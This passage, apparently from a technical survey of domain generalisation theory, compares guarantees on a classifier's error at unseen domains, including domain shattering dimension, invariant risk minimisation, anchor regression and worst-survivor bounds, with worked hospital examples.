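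Neither inequality bounds the error at a particular hospital. Suppose 95% of hospitals are urban, with an error of 0.02, and 5% are rural, with an error of 0.9. The average error is 0.064, and 95% of hospitals have an error of at most 0.02. A rural hospital knows it is rural, so it cannot rely on either figure. To give it a guarantee, the developer would have to take rural hospitals as the population, and may have no data from any of them.

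### How many domains are enough

A predictor with low average error can still fail badly on a few domains. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) ask instead for a predictor whose error is at most τ on all but a small share γ of domains. Their only assumption about how the domains are related is that some predictor in H has an error somewhat below τ on every domain, even if it isn't the best predictor for any of them.

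The answer depends on the domain shattering dimension. A set of domains is α-shattered at τ if, for every way of splitting the set into two groups, some predictor in H has error below τ − α on every domain in one group and above τ on every domain in the other. The dimension is the size of the largest such set. It is analogous to the VC dimension, with domains in place of inputs.

The four threshold rules for the blood marker give a small example. At hospital 1, 20% of patients have low readings and are ill, 20% have middle readings and are healthy, and 60% have high readings and are ill. At hospital 2, every patient has a middle reading and is ill. With τ = 0.3 and α = 0.05, an error below 0.25 is acceptable and one above 0.3 is not.

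| Rule | Error at hospital 1 | Error at hospital 2 | Acceptable at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone | 0.2 | 0 | Both |
| Flag middle and high | 0.4 | 0 | Hospital 2 only |
| Flag high only | 0.2 | 1 | Hospital 1 only |
| Flag no one | 0.8 | 1 | Neither |

All four combinations occur, so the rules shatter the two hospitals. A developer who has seen only hospital 1 cannot tell "flag everyone" from "flag high only", even though "flag high only" is wrong about every patient at hospital 2. Shattering three domains would take eight rules, so the dimension here is 2. The VC dimension of these rules is only 1, because no threshold rule flags a low reading without also flagging a high one.

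The domain shattering dimension can therefore exceed the VC dimension d, but Dwork and colleagues prove that it is at most of order d log(1/α).

1. If H shatters k domains, there are 2ᵏ predictors, any two of which differ in error by more than α on at least one of the domains.
2. A sample of order k/α² examples from each domain is enough to preserve all these differences, so any two of the predictors disagree on some example in the combined sample.
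3. A class with VC dimension d can label N examples in at most about (eN/d)ᵈ ways, where e is the base of natural logarithms.
4. So 2ᵏ is at most about (eN/d)ᵈ, with N of order k²/α². Solving for k gives the result.

They also construct classes that reach this order, using long rows of thresholds whose errors alternate just above and just below 0.3. For a fixed margin α, any class that is learnable on a single domain is therefore also learnable across random domains. The dimension can also be far below d, and it is at most 1 if all the domains are sufficiently similar.

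The learner in their theorem minimises the highest error on the sampled domains, as in group distributionally robust optimisation, given enough examples to estimate those errors well. Pooled ERM can fail at this task. Given one predictor with an error of 0.3 everywhere and another with errors of 0 on half the domains and 0.5 on the other half, ERM prefers the latter because its average is 0.25. If the domain shattering dimension is D, the share of new domains on which the chosen predictor exceeds τ is at most of order

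(D log² n + log(1/δ))/n.

Dwork and colleagues prove a lower bound of order (D + log(1/δ))/n, though for a slightly stricter threshold and after adding a few domains to the family. They acknowledge that the dimension is generally hard to compute.

A rule that is unacceptable at more than a share γ of hospitals looks acceptable at all n source hospitals with probability at most (1 − γ)ⁿ. With four threshold rules, the probability that this happens for at least one of them is at most 4(1 − γ)ⁿ. Being 95% confident that the chosen rule is unacceptable at no more than 10% of hospitals therefore requires 42 source hospitals. With only three, at the same confidence level, the rule could be unacceptable at up to 77% of hospitals.

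The central lemma does not depend on the assumption that a universally acceptable predictor exists, because it covers any predictor in H that does well on all the sampled domains. If training produces such a predictor, the guarantee follows from the random draw. If it does not, the assumption was probably wrong or the data too sparse. The outcome of training cannot show whether the domains were drawn at random.

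### A bound based on curvature

*Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, November 2026) argues that earlier bounds treat domains like ordinary data points and ignore the geometry of the space of distributions. It restates the Rademacher bound with one sampling term that shrinks as mn, the total number of examples, grows. The restated bound cannot be correct, because it fails for the single classifier that is right at half of hospitals and wrong at the other half when the only source is one hospital with millions of patients. Both complexity terms are then 0 and the sampling term is negligible, so if the classifier is right at the source hospital, the bound puts the average error near 0, although the true average is ½. The theorem in Li and colleagues' paper avoids this problem because it has a separate term in n.

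The new bound also has a separate term for the number of domains. It describes each domain by the distribution D of its features. Let ν be the average of these distributions over the population. The bound then requires a finite value of

C = the largest value, over possible targets, of ∫ (dD/dν)² dν,

where dD/dν is the density of D relative to ν. The quantity C − 1 is the largest χ² divergence between a target and the average domain, so the targets lie in a χ² ball of the kind used in robust optimisation. Wang, Bai and colleagues assume covariate shift as well, and they draw the sources from the same restricted population. In addition to complexity terms and the usual variation among examples, the bound contains a term of order

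2√( (C − 1) ln(2/δ) / (nK) ),

where K > 0 is a lower bound on the curvature of the feature space. A small sphere is more strongly curved than a large one, so K is larger for it.

For risks between 0 and 1, the standard argument without geometry gives a term of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). The geometric term is smaller only if K exceeds 8(C − 1). In the original blood-marker example, the divergence C − 1 is 0.63, so K has to exceed about 5. With K = 1, three sources and δ = 0.05, the geometric term in that example is 1.76 and the standard one is 0.78. If each of 1,000 equally common hospitals leaves its own recognisable trace in the features, C − 1 is 999 and K has to exceed about 8,000. The developer cannot determine C from the source data either, because C depends on the most unusual target.

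Curvature also depends on scale. Halving all distances in the feature space quadruples K without changing any prediction, so a large K means little without a limit on how fast the loss changes with the features.

Wang, Bai and colleagues trained networks whose features lie on spheres of adjustable radius, using PACS and two other image collections. In most cases, the gap between target error and average training error was smaller with smaller spheres and with more source domains, although the largest configuration, with six sources, included artificial domains made by mixing the styles of real ones. Neither pattern was clear when photographs were the target in PACS. The theory predicts a smaller gap, but the gap also narrows when training error rises, so a smaller gap does not by itself mean fewer mistakes on the target.

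### Does the population exist?

In the earlier *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, the same group (Wang, Bai and colleagues) wrote that the space of all domain distributions lacks a strict definition, and that the existence of a meta-distribution on it is an "open and debatable problem". They gave this as a reason to bound the risk on arbitrary targets rather than assume that domains are drawn at random.

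Standard probability theory is enough to define a meta-distribution, which is a probability distribution over distributions. Holzleitner and colleagues give the construction in a footnote. Two distributions are close if they assign similar averages to bounded continuous functions, and the measurable sets are those generated by the resulting open sets. This makes the space of distributions an ordinary measurable space, on which one can define probabilities. Blanchard and colleagues use the same structure and point out that if the inputs form a compact metric space, the distributions over them do too. For example, giving each hospital on a list of 500 the same probability defines a meta-distribution, and so does drawing the share of ill patients uniformly between 0 and 40%. The space of distributions has infinite dimension, which can make learning slow, but the meta-distribution is still well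 defined.

A shortage of domains is a more serious problem. PACS has four, and the tissue data in *WILDS* come from five hospitals. Albuquerque and colleagues also define a meta-distribution in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, but they call estimates of the average risk "uninformative for a practical number of source domains". Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, prove that in the worst case, the number of training domains needed to come within ε of the best possible error grows at least polynomially in 1/ε. They blame the shortage of training domains for the failure of specialised methods to beat ERM on benchmarks.

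The approach works better when each domain is a person. Zhu and colleagues trained on 1,252 Amazon reviewers, for which the last term of the Rademacher bound is 0.12, and tested on 1,334 others. If the test reviewers were a random sample of all reviewers, the average error over all reviewers would be at most 3.4 percentage points above the measured error, with 95% confidence. Dividing the data from three hospitals into thousands of patients does not produce a comparable sample of hospitals, because patients from the same hospital share its scanner and laboratory.

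Even a thousand domains are of limited use if they are not drawn at random from the population of interest. Hospitals that share data, for example, tend to have research staff and digital archives. Dwork, Hu and Shao were motivated by the transfer of medical research from well-funded institutions to remote communities, the case in which the assumption of a common population is hardest to defend. If the hospitals that supply data come from one meta-distribution and those that use the classifier from another, the average risk can differ by as much as the total variation distance between the two. Source data are not enough to determine that distance, for the same reason that they are not enough to determine the distance to a single target.

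*Mixup-Induced Domain Extrapolation for Domain Generalization* (Cao and Chen, 2024) gives a bound with a term that measures how far the learner's distribution over predictors moves during training. The term may appear to measure a difference between two populations of domains, but the theorem assumes that all domains come from one. The term also shrinks to zero as the number of sources grows, which a difference between populations would not do. With three sources and δ = 0.05, that part of the bound is already above 1 even if the learner's distribution has not moved.

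In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues drop the random draw and let an adversary choose the domains. Alternatively, a health authority could make the draw random by picking 150 hospitals by lottery from a national register and paying for labelled test samples at each. The measured average would then be within 0.1 of the average for all hospitals on the register that day, but it would not cover hospitals that opened the following year or those in other countries.

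## Assuming that something stays invariant

Hospitals in different countries may have different patients, treatments and laboratories, but the same exposures may make people ill in all of them. A developer can assume that some relationship between input and label is the same in every domain, and predict from that relationship alone. If the assumption is true, the predictor can still work on a target that differs greatly from the sources in other respects.

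### Predicting from causes

The usual argument for such an assumption is causal. The direct causes of a label are the variables that enter the process producing it. An intervention, such as a new treatment or the recalibration of a machine, changes the process that produces some variable. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the observation that the distribution of the label given all its direct causes does not change under interventions on other variables. The conditional distribution may change if the intervention acts on the label itself, or if the predictor leaves out some of the causes.

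A classifier built on the causes has the same error rate in every domain for each combination of their values, but its overall error rate can change with how common each combination is. Suppose the only cause is an exposure with three levels, and a classifier errs on 2% of patients with low exposure, 20% with medium and 5% with high. If the sources have 70%, 10% and 20% of patients at these levels, the overall error rate is 4.4%. If the target has 20%, 60% and 20%, it is 13.4%. No mix of the three levels can raise the overall rate above 20%, however much the scanners or treatments differ, but a target with a fourth level of exposure could.

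Whether an image causes its label depends on where the label comes from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that when people label images by looking at them, the image is a cause of the label. If pathologists at every hospital label images by the same criteria, the covariate shift assumption holds. But if the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result, the tumour causes both, and the relationship between image and label may change from one hospital to the next.

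### A linear example

Let X₁ be a patient's exposure to a toxin, Y the damage to the liver, and X₂ the level of an enzyme that responds to the damage:

Y = X₁ + U,  X₂ = kY + V.

Here X₁, U and V are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The coefficient k depends on how a hospital treats its patients, and is negative where the sickest receive a drug that lowers the enzyme. It is 0.5 at one source hospital and 1.5 at the other. Measured by mean squared error, the risk of a predictor aX₁ + bX₂ is

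(1 − a − bk)² + (1 − bk)² + b².

With equal amounts of data from the two sources, ERM settles on 0.6X₁ + 0.4X₂. The causal predictor is simply X₁.

| Hospital | Risk of the ERM predictor | Risk of the causal predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Source, k = 1.5 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Source, k = 0.5 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Target, k = 0 | 1.32 | 1 |
| Target, k = −0.5 | 1.96 | 1 |
| Target, k = −1.5 | 3.72 | 1 |

The enzyme is useful as long as it behaves roughly as it did at the sources. ERM has the lower risk whenever k is between about 0.31 and 3.19, so a developer who discards the enzyme accepts a higher risk on targets similar to the sources in exchange for protection against large errors on very different ones. For example, Arjovsky and colleagues consider an intervention that sets X₂ to a million. The ERM predictor would then be wrong by about 400,000, while the causal predictor would do as well as before.

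The risk of the causal predictor is the variance of U, which the developer can estimate from the sources. Neither k nor the distribution of exposure affects this risk, so the calculation needs no distance to the target. This relies on the assumption that Y = X₁ + U also holds at the target, with the same variance of U. If exposure protected the target's patients, so that Y = −X₁ + U, the source data would look the same but the causal predictor's risk would be 5. Arjovsky and colleagues let the variance of the noise differ between domains within a finite range. The maximum variance then bounds the risk, but the developer has to supply that maximum.

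### Testing for invariance across sources

The developer may not know which inputs are causes. Peters and colleagues' method, invariant causal prediction, looks for them by comparing the sources.

1. For each subset of the inputs, fit a linear regression of the label on that subset.
2. Test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the errors are the same at every source, and keep the subsets that pass.
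3. Return the inputs that belong to every subset kept.

If the true set of causes is invariant and the test wrongly rejects an invariant subset with probability at most α, then the method returns only inputs from the true set with probability at least 1 − α. The method returns the intersection of all subsets that pass the test, so if the true set passes, the intersection cannot contain anything outside it.

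In the liver example, the best coefficients for exposure and enzyme together are 0.8 and 0.4 at the first source but 0.31 and 0.46 at the second, so the pair fails. The enzyme alone also fails, with coefficients of 0.67 and 0.55. Exposure alone passes, but so does the empty subset, because liver damage has the same distribution at both sources. The method therefore returns nothing. If exposure varied more at one source than at the other, liver damage would too. The empty subset would then fail, given enough data, and the method would return exposure. With a single source, every subset passes, so the method always returns nothing.

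Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more when experimenters had disabled other genes than when they had not, which rules out the empty subset. Accounting for the activity of a second gene left no significant difference, so the second gene is a plausible cause.

This caution is a drawback for a developer who wants predictions, because a predictor built on an incomplete list of causes need not be invariant. The search also has to consider every subset of the inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. The causes must also be among the inputs, a requirement that is difficult to apply to images because no single pixel causes a diagnosis.

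### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues replace the subset of inputs with a learned representation Φ, which turns an input into features. A second function w turns the features into a prediction. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) chooses both:

minimise Σ Rᵢ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: w minimises Rᵢ(w′ ∘ Φ) over all functions w′, for every source i.

Under the constraint, no source could lower its risk by using its own w. For squared error, this means that patients with the same features have the same average label at every source where those features occur. Among the representations that satisfy the constraint, IRM selects the one with the lowest total risk.

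The problem is hard to solve because every constraint contains a minimisation of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty with weight η:

minimise Σ [ Rᵢ(Φ) + η · (slope of Rᵢ(w · Φ) in w, at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

The slope is zero at a source if multiplying all the predictions by a slightly different number would not lower the risk there.

Two sources are not enough for IRM to single out exposure in the liver example. The predictor (4X₂ − X₁)/7 also satisfies the constraint at both hospitals, and its average source risk is exactly 1, the same as the causal predictor's. At a target with k = −1.5, this predictor's risk is 7.8, more than twice ERM's. A third source with k = 1 would rule out this predictor and leave exposure as the best invariant linear predictor.

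This agrees with Arjovsky and colleagues' main theorem, which covers linear models. If there are d inputs and the representation keeps r independent combinations of them, a predictor that is invariant across d − r + d/r sufficiently varied sources is invariant across all domains. With d = 2 and r = 1, that is three sources. The theorem assumes that the label depends linearly on some hidden variable in the same way in every domain, so it derives invariance at the target by assuming that this relationship already holds there.

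### Coloured digits

The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. A classifier must tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones, but 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can be at most 75% accurate. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one source, 90% in the other and 10% in the target.

| Training method | Accuracy on the sources | Accuracy on the target |
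|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The result for IRM came partly from using the target to choose the network. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, note that Arjovsky and colleagues trained networks with random settings and kept the one with the best worst-case accuracy over the sources and the target. When Kamath and colleagues ran the comparison with random settings, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower target loss than ERM. But choosing a network by its performance on the sources would have picked one that did worse on the target than always predicting zero.

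They also found a case where the method fails even with unlimited data. In this case, the digit matches the label 90% of the time everywhere, while colour matches it 80% of the time at one source, 75% at the other and 10% at the target. With labels coded as −1 and +1, half the mean squared error on the target is 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the predictor that satisfies IRMv1's condition perfectly.

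This happens because the condition gives only one equation per source. Where digit and colour both point to +1, this predictor's output is 0.956, but the average label is 0.946 at the first source and 0.929 at the second. Where the digit points to +1 and the colour to −1, the output is 0.294, but the averages are 0.385 and 0.5. The output is too high in the first case and too low in the second, and the two errors cancel at each source. More sources would not help as long as colour matched the label more than 72% of the time in all of them. With neural networks on real coloured digits, the difference was smaller, and ERM and IRMv1 did about equally well.

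Exact IRM avoids this failure but is sensitive to sampling error. Every correlation in a finite sample differs slightly from its population value, so it is very likely that no useful predictor satisfies the constraint exactly.

### Too few sources, or a target too far away

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a classification model in which some features have the same relationship to the label everywhere and others, the environmental features, do not. For linear models, they prove that invariant risk minimization (IRM) finds the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more sources than environmental features. If each source is a hospital and there are 1,000 environmental features, IRM needs data from at least 1,001 hospitals.

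For example, suppose there are two environmental features, each with variance 1. For patients with label +1, their averages are 2 and 1 at the first hospital and 1 and 2 at the second. For patients with label −1, the signs are reversed. Neither feature is stable on its own, but for label +1 their sum averages 3 at both hospitals, so IRM's invariance condition does not rule it out. At a target where the label +1 averages are −1 and −1, the sum points to the wrong label. A third source hospital with averages of 1 and 1 would rule out the sum, which would average 2 there instead of 3, and no other combination of the two features would be stable across all three hospitals. In general, each source adds one equation, and a solution exists if there are at least as many environmental features as equations. Such a combination can have a lower source risk than the invariant features, in which case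 IRM selects it instead.

When the features are nonlinear functions of the input, even many sources may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that relies on the invariant features close to the source data and behaves like ERM everywhere else. With 1,000 environmental features and one choice of constants, it departs from the best invariant predictor on fewer than one source example in 10⁵⁴. No one could distinguish the two using a sample of realistic size, and IRMv1's penalty is close to zero for both. On a target far enough from every source, the constructed predictor is effectively ERM, and if the environmental correlations reverse strongly enough, it is wrong about nearly every patient.

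The theorem proves that IRMv1's objective allows such a predictor, but not that training would find it. Networks may well learn simpler rules instead. Relying on that tendency, however, requires an assumption about the learner and the target that the invariance penalty does not provide.

### The expansion function

Exact invariance is rare in practice, so Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) ask in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* how much a nearly invariant feature may change in unseen domains. They define two properties of a single feature φ over a set of domains.

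- Its variation is the largest distance between its distributions in any two of the domains, among examples with the same label. It is 0 for a feature that behaves identically everywhere.
- Its informativeness measures how well it separates the labels. For each pair of labels, take the distance between the feature's distributions under the two labels in the domain where that distance is smallest, then average over the pairs.

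An expansion function s limits how fast variation can grow. It must be increasing, with s(x) ≥ x, and s(x) must approach s(0) = 0 as x approaches 0. A problem is learnable if there are an expansion function s and a threshold δ such that every feature with informativeness of at least δ on the sources satisfies

variation over all domains ≤ s(variation over the sources).

The threshold excludes features that are stable on the sources only because they contain nothing but noise.

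Suppose the problem is learnable with δ no higher than the informativeness of a classifier's features, and let v be the largest source variation of any weighted combination of those features. If each label is equally common in every domain and the last layer of the classifier is linear, then

(highest risk in any domain) − (highest source risk) ≤ constant × s(v).

The gap therefore goes to zero as the features become invariant on the sources. Ye and colleagues also prove that, for some problems, no better rate is possible. Without the linear last layer, the exponent of s(v) falls from 1 to α²/(α + d)², where d is the number of features and α describes how quickly their distributions tail off. With the 2,048 features of the image network in their experiments and α = 10, raising an s(v) of one in a million to this exponent gives 0.9997, so the bound is useless. They note that α can be much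 larger than d for Gaussian features, which brings the exponent close to 1.

Colored MNIST is learnable in this sense. The match between colour and label differs by 10 percentage points between the sources and by 80 points between the most distant pair of domains, so s(x) = 8x is an expansion function. In a modified version, every source image has a red background if labelled 0 and a blue one if labelled 1, while all other domains reverse the colours. Colour then has zero variation on the sources and maximum variation overall, so no expansion function works, because s(0) must be 0. Raising δ does not help, because colour is as informative as a feature can be.

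Specifying the expansion function requires an assumption about the target. The factor of 8 for Colored MNIST comes from knowing that colour will match the label 10% of the time in the target domain. If it matched 70% of the time, the same two sources would give a factor of 2. Ye and colleagues estimated an expansion function for Office-Home, a collection of images in four styles, by plotting about two million features from thousands of trained networks. They found one for informativeness thresholds of 0.15 and above, but the estimate uses variation over all domains, including those withheld from training. In their method for choosing between models, they call the function "unknown" and replace the quantity that depends on it with a rule of thumb.

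Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) use a different invariance in *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization*. They require that any classifier close to the best on the source also be close to the best on the target. This can hold even when the domains are very different. In one of their examples, negative inputs always have label 1 and the others never do, but negative inputs make up 10% of the source and 90% of the target. The total variation distance between the domains is 0.8, yet a threshold at zero classifies both perfectly. Their bound on target error uses the largest difference in excess risk between the domains, and they state that here too, evaluating it requires information from the target.

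### Beyond the observed range

Even a correct list of causes and an unchanged mechanism do not determine what happens at values that no source contains. Suppose exposure at the sources runs from 0 to 10 and average liver damage equals exposure over that range. Beyond 10, damage may keep rising or level off, and in both cases the mechanism can be the same at every hospital. A predictor that continues the line gives 15 for a target patient with an exposure of 15, but the average damage at that exposure could be 10. Here the input x* is an extreme value of a genuine cause. Arjovsky and colleagues concede in their paper's closing dialogue that without prior knowledge there is no reason to expect success outside the range of inputs covered by the sources.

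*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) uses causal models to describe the plausible targets and gives conditions under which the training distribution determines the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over them. The conditions depend on the class of possible functions, the training distribution and the interventions allowed, and the paper proves that some of them are necessary. One assumption that makes extrapolation possible is that the true function is differentiable and continues as a straight line beyond the observed range. That would settle the liver example in favour of 15, but only a toxicologist could say whether the assumption holds.

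Kamath and colleagues ask a similar question about domains that are each determined by a parameter θ, such as the strength of a correlation. If the probabilities change continuously with θ, a predictor can be invariant over an interval of θ and fail outside it, because the domains may start to change in a new way. If there are finitely many inputs and labels and the probabilities are analytic functions of θ, meaning that their values on any small interval determine them everywhere, then almost any two sources reveal all the invariances that IRM looks for. Both results allow unlimited data from each source, but they differ in what they assume about unobserved domains.

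### Protection against shifts of limited size

The causal predictor guards against changes of any size, which is often more than a developer needs. If doctors can say that k lies between 0.5 and 2.5 at every hospital, the predictor 0.8X₁ + 0.4X₂ has a risk of at most 0.8 at each one, while the causal predictor has a risk of 1.

Anchor regression, a method from statistics, applies this idea to linear models where domains differ by additive shifts. Suppose k is 1 everywhere, but each hospital's machine adds a fixed offset c to the enzyme reading, so that X₂ = Y + V + c, with c = 1 at one source and −1 at the other. Anchor regression splits the squared error into a part that comes from differences between the hospitals' average errors and a part that remains within hospitals. It then minimises

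(error within hospitals) + γ × (error between hospitals).

Setting γ = 1 gives ERM. In this example, the sum for any γ equals the predictor's highest risk over all offsets with c² ≤ γ, so γ = 4 protects against offsets up to twice as large as those in the source domains.

| Predictor | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: ⅔X₁ + ⅓X₂ | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 3.33 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 4: ⅚X₁ + ⅙X₂ | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.42 |
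| Causal: X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As γ grows, the anchor predictor approaches the causal one. The sources show the directions in which hospitals differ, and γ sets how much further the target may shift in those directions. The developer has to choose γ, just as they would have to choose the radius of a ball around the sources. If both machines had the same offset, the second term would be zero for every predictor with an intercept, and no value of γ would protect against a new offset.

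Sometimes the mechanism that produces the label differs between domains, as when people judge the same remark differently. Zhu and colleagues analyse this case. Treating the person as another cause of the label restores the invariance, but a new person is then a value of that cause that appears in no source domain.

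## Promising only what the sources support

Every guarantee so far bounds the target risk by assuming something about where the target lies or what it shares with the sources. In *Rural Readiness*, published in October 2026, Dwork and colleagues drop all such assumptions, along with the absolute bound. They promise only that the classifier will do at least about as well on any target as the worst rule that the source data could not exclude.

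The motivating case is again the transfer of diagnostic tools from well-funded hospitals to rural populations, which Deng, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Representation via Representations*, described as a kind of fairness. They asked whether data from some populations of interest are enough to find a predictor with a small error on all of them, assuming one exists. The two-worlds argument shows that such data are not enough in general.

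### Competing with the worst survivor

Choose an error limit β. A rule in H survives if its risk is at most β on every source, so a single source with a higher risk is enough to eliminate it. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its classifier ĥ satisfies

R_T(ĥ) ≤ (highest R_T(h) among the survivors h) + ε, for every target T.

One classifier has to satisfy this for all targets at once, including targets with reversed labels. Any rule that does well on every source satisfies it, because its risk on a target cannot exceed the highest risk among such rules on that target. The learner therefore only has to find one such rule. It can estimate every rule's error on each source, discard the rules that do badly on any source, and return any rule that is left.

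The one remaining assumption is that some rule h* in H has a risk of at most α on every source, where α is below β. Without it, there might be no survivors. The assumption does not require h* to work on the target, so a developer can check it with source data alone, by finding a rule that does well on large held-back samples from all the sources.

The assumption can fail. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) defines a similar set for models trained jointly by many institutions or devices. A model belongs to the set if its performance is close to a baseline model's for at least a share t of participants. The paper notes that for high t the set may be empty, because the participants' data differ too much for any one model to suit them.

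### A shape rule and a colour rule

In the earlier example, cats are black and dogs are white in the sources, and the colours are reversed in the target. Suppose H contains two rules. The shape rule classifies animals by outline and misclassifies 5% of images in every domain. The colour rule calls black animals cats and white animals dogs. At each of 100 identical sources, 98% of animals have the usual colour, so the colour rule misclassifies 2% of images. Let β be 0.1 and ε be 0.02.

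Both rules remain candidates. On a target where 98% of animals have the opposite colour, the colour rule misclassifies 98% of images, so the guarantee is 0.98 + 0.02 = 1, which is vacuous. The learner may return the colour rule and still satisfy the guarantee, although tossing a coin for each image would be wrong only half the time.

Now suppose that at one of the 100 sources, half the cats and half the dogs are black and the rest are white. The colour rule misclassifies about 50% of the images there, so only the shape rule now survives, and the guarantee on the reversed target falls to 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. Pooled ERM would still choose the colour rule, because its average error over the 100 sources is only 0.025.

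The 0.07 guarantee depends on the assumption that the shape rule misclassifies 5% of target images too. If the target consisted of rough sketches and the rule misclassified 40% of them, the guarantee would be 0.42, even though the source data would be the same.

### How much source data this takes

Let d be the VC dimension of H and n the number of sources. Dwork and colleagues prove that, up to constant and logarithmic factors, the total number of labelled source examples needed in the worst case is

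β/(β − α)² · n(d + log(1/δ)).

A lower β eliminates more rules and can only strengthen the guarantee, but it requires more data. With α = 0.05, the first factor is about 9 for β = 0.2, 40 for β = 0.1 and 600 for β = 0.06.

Surprisingly, n multiplies d. *Rural Readiness* contrasts this with finding one predictor that does well on n known distributions. For that problem, *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) gives an algorithm whose sample requirement grows roughly with d + n.

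A small version of the proof's construction shows why competing with the survivors is harder. Each patient has seven yes-or-no findings, and each of seven rules predicts the label from a different finding. Rule 1 has an error of 5% at all three sources. Each of the other six rules has an error of 15% at one source and 5% at the other two, with two rules at 15% for each source. The rules' errors are independent. With β = 0.1, only rule 1 survives. On the target, the findings are independent coin tosses and the label always equals finding 1, so the guarantee allows an error of only ε.

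| Predictor | Error at each source | Error on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 5% | 0% |
| Majority vote of all seven rules | Below 0.1% | 34% |

The vote is far better than rule 1 at every source, but it doesn't satisfy the guarantee. To satisfy it for small ε, the learner has to identify rule 1. Only data from a given source can show which rules fail there, so every source has to supply enough examples to eliminate its own bad rules, and these n requirements add up.

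The requirement falls to about (d + n + log(1/δ))/(β − 2α)² if H contains every majority vote of its rules and β is more than 2α. But a class with more rules can have worse survivors. If we add all the votes to H in the example, a vote among three of the rules other than rule 1 has an error of at most 3.5% at every source, so it survives. It is wrong for half the target's patients, and the guarantee there weakens from ε to ½ + ε.

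### Allowing a few failures

Dwork and colleagues also consider a weaker benchmark, in which a rule survives even if its risk exceeds β on up to a share γ of the sources. For γ between 1/n and ¼, the requirement becomes

β/(β − α)² · (1/γ)(d + log(1/δ)),

again up to constant and logarithmic factors. With 100 sources and γ = 0.05, 1/γ is 20, so the need for data falls about fivefold.

One of the learners shows why n disappears. It repeatedly picks a source at random, draws a small batch of examples, and records every rule whose error on that batch is above the midpoint of α and β. After enough rounds, it returns the rule it recorded least often. It records h* rarely, and less often than a rule that fails at more than 5 of 100 sources. Because the learner doesn't need to visit every source, it need not draw more examples from thousands of sources than from a few dozen.

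Requiring less weakens the guarantee. The table shows the shape and colour rules again, with different numbers of the 100 sources having animals of mixed colours.

| Sources with mixed colours | Choice of pooled ERM | Guarantee on the reversed target, no failures allowed | Guarantee with γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Colour rule | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Colour rule | 0.07 | 1 |
| 6 | Colour rule | 0.07 | 0.07 |

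If a single unusual source is the only evidence against a shortcut, that evidence is lost under the weaker benchmark. Dwork and colleagues suggest using this benchmark when some sources may be anomalous. But their theorem still requires h* to do well on every source, so a hospital with badly recorded diagnoses could violate an assumption the method needs.

The weaker benchmark is more useful when the sources are random draws from a meta-distribution. The paper proves that, for every survivor, the share of new domains on which its risk exceeds β by more than a chosen margin is then at most γ plus a term that shrinks as n grows. The number of domains needed still depends on the domain shattering dimension. If γ is fixed, the number of labelled examples does not grow with n, whereas the earlier analysis by Dwork and colleagues needed roughly n × d examples because it required accurate error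 estimates on every source.

### Labelled examples from the target

One might expect a few diagnoses from the rural hospital to replace a lot of source data. In the worst case they do not. Dwork and colleagues prove that the source requirement stays the same, up to constant factors, until the number of labelled target examples reaches the order of

(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

That many examples are enough to learn from the target alone. With d = 50, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 5,300 examples, ignoring constants. If every survivor is perfect on the target, ε replaces ε² in the formula, which lowers the threshold to about 530.

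Small target samples can still be useful despite this result. Twenty labelled images from the reversed target would almost certainly expose the colour rule, because testing one or two finished rules is easy. The theorem is about searching a class so large that a small target sample leaves too many candidates, and it covers the worst class of a given VC dimension. A developer whose sources have already narrowed the candidates to a handful is in a much better position.

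### The target's place in the guarantee

The developer cannot calculate the worst survivor's target risk, W, because it depends on the target's inputs and labels. W is an unseen-domain term like the divergence and the joint error, but it is part of the standard of comparison. The theorem therefore cannot give a rural hospital an error rate.

The guarantee does separate two tasks that the earlier bounds combine. Finding a survivor requires only source data. Limiting W requires an assumption, and any of the earlier ones that covers all the survivors will do. If the target is a mixture of the sources, for example, every survivor has a risk of at most β there, so W is at most β and the learner's risk is at most β + ε. Without that assumption, Ben-David and colleagues' bound applies to every survivor and gives

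W ≤ β + ½ d(Pᵢ, T) + λᵢ

for each source i. The relative guarantee is therefore never worse than this bound plus ε, and it can be much better if the rules responsible for a large divergence have already failed at some source.

For a rich class such as a neural network, W may be close to 1 on many targets. A network could classify animals in photographs correctly by their outlines but label every sketch a cat. No number of photographic sources would rule this network out, even though it would misclassify every sketched dog. A developer can exclude such rules by choosing a smaller H, but the smaller class may not contain a rule that works on all the sources.

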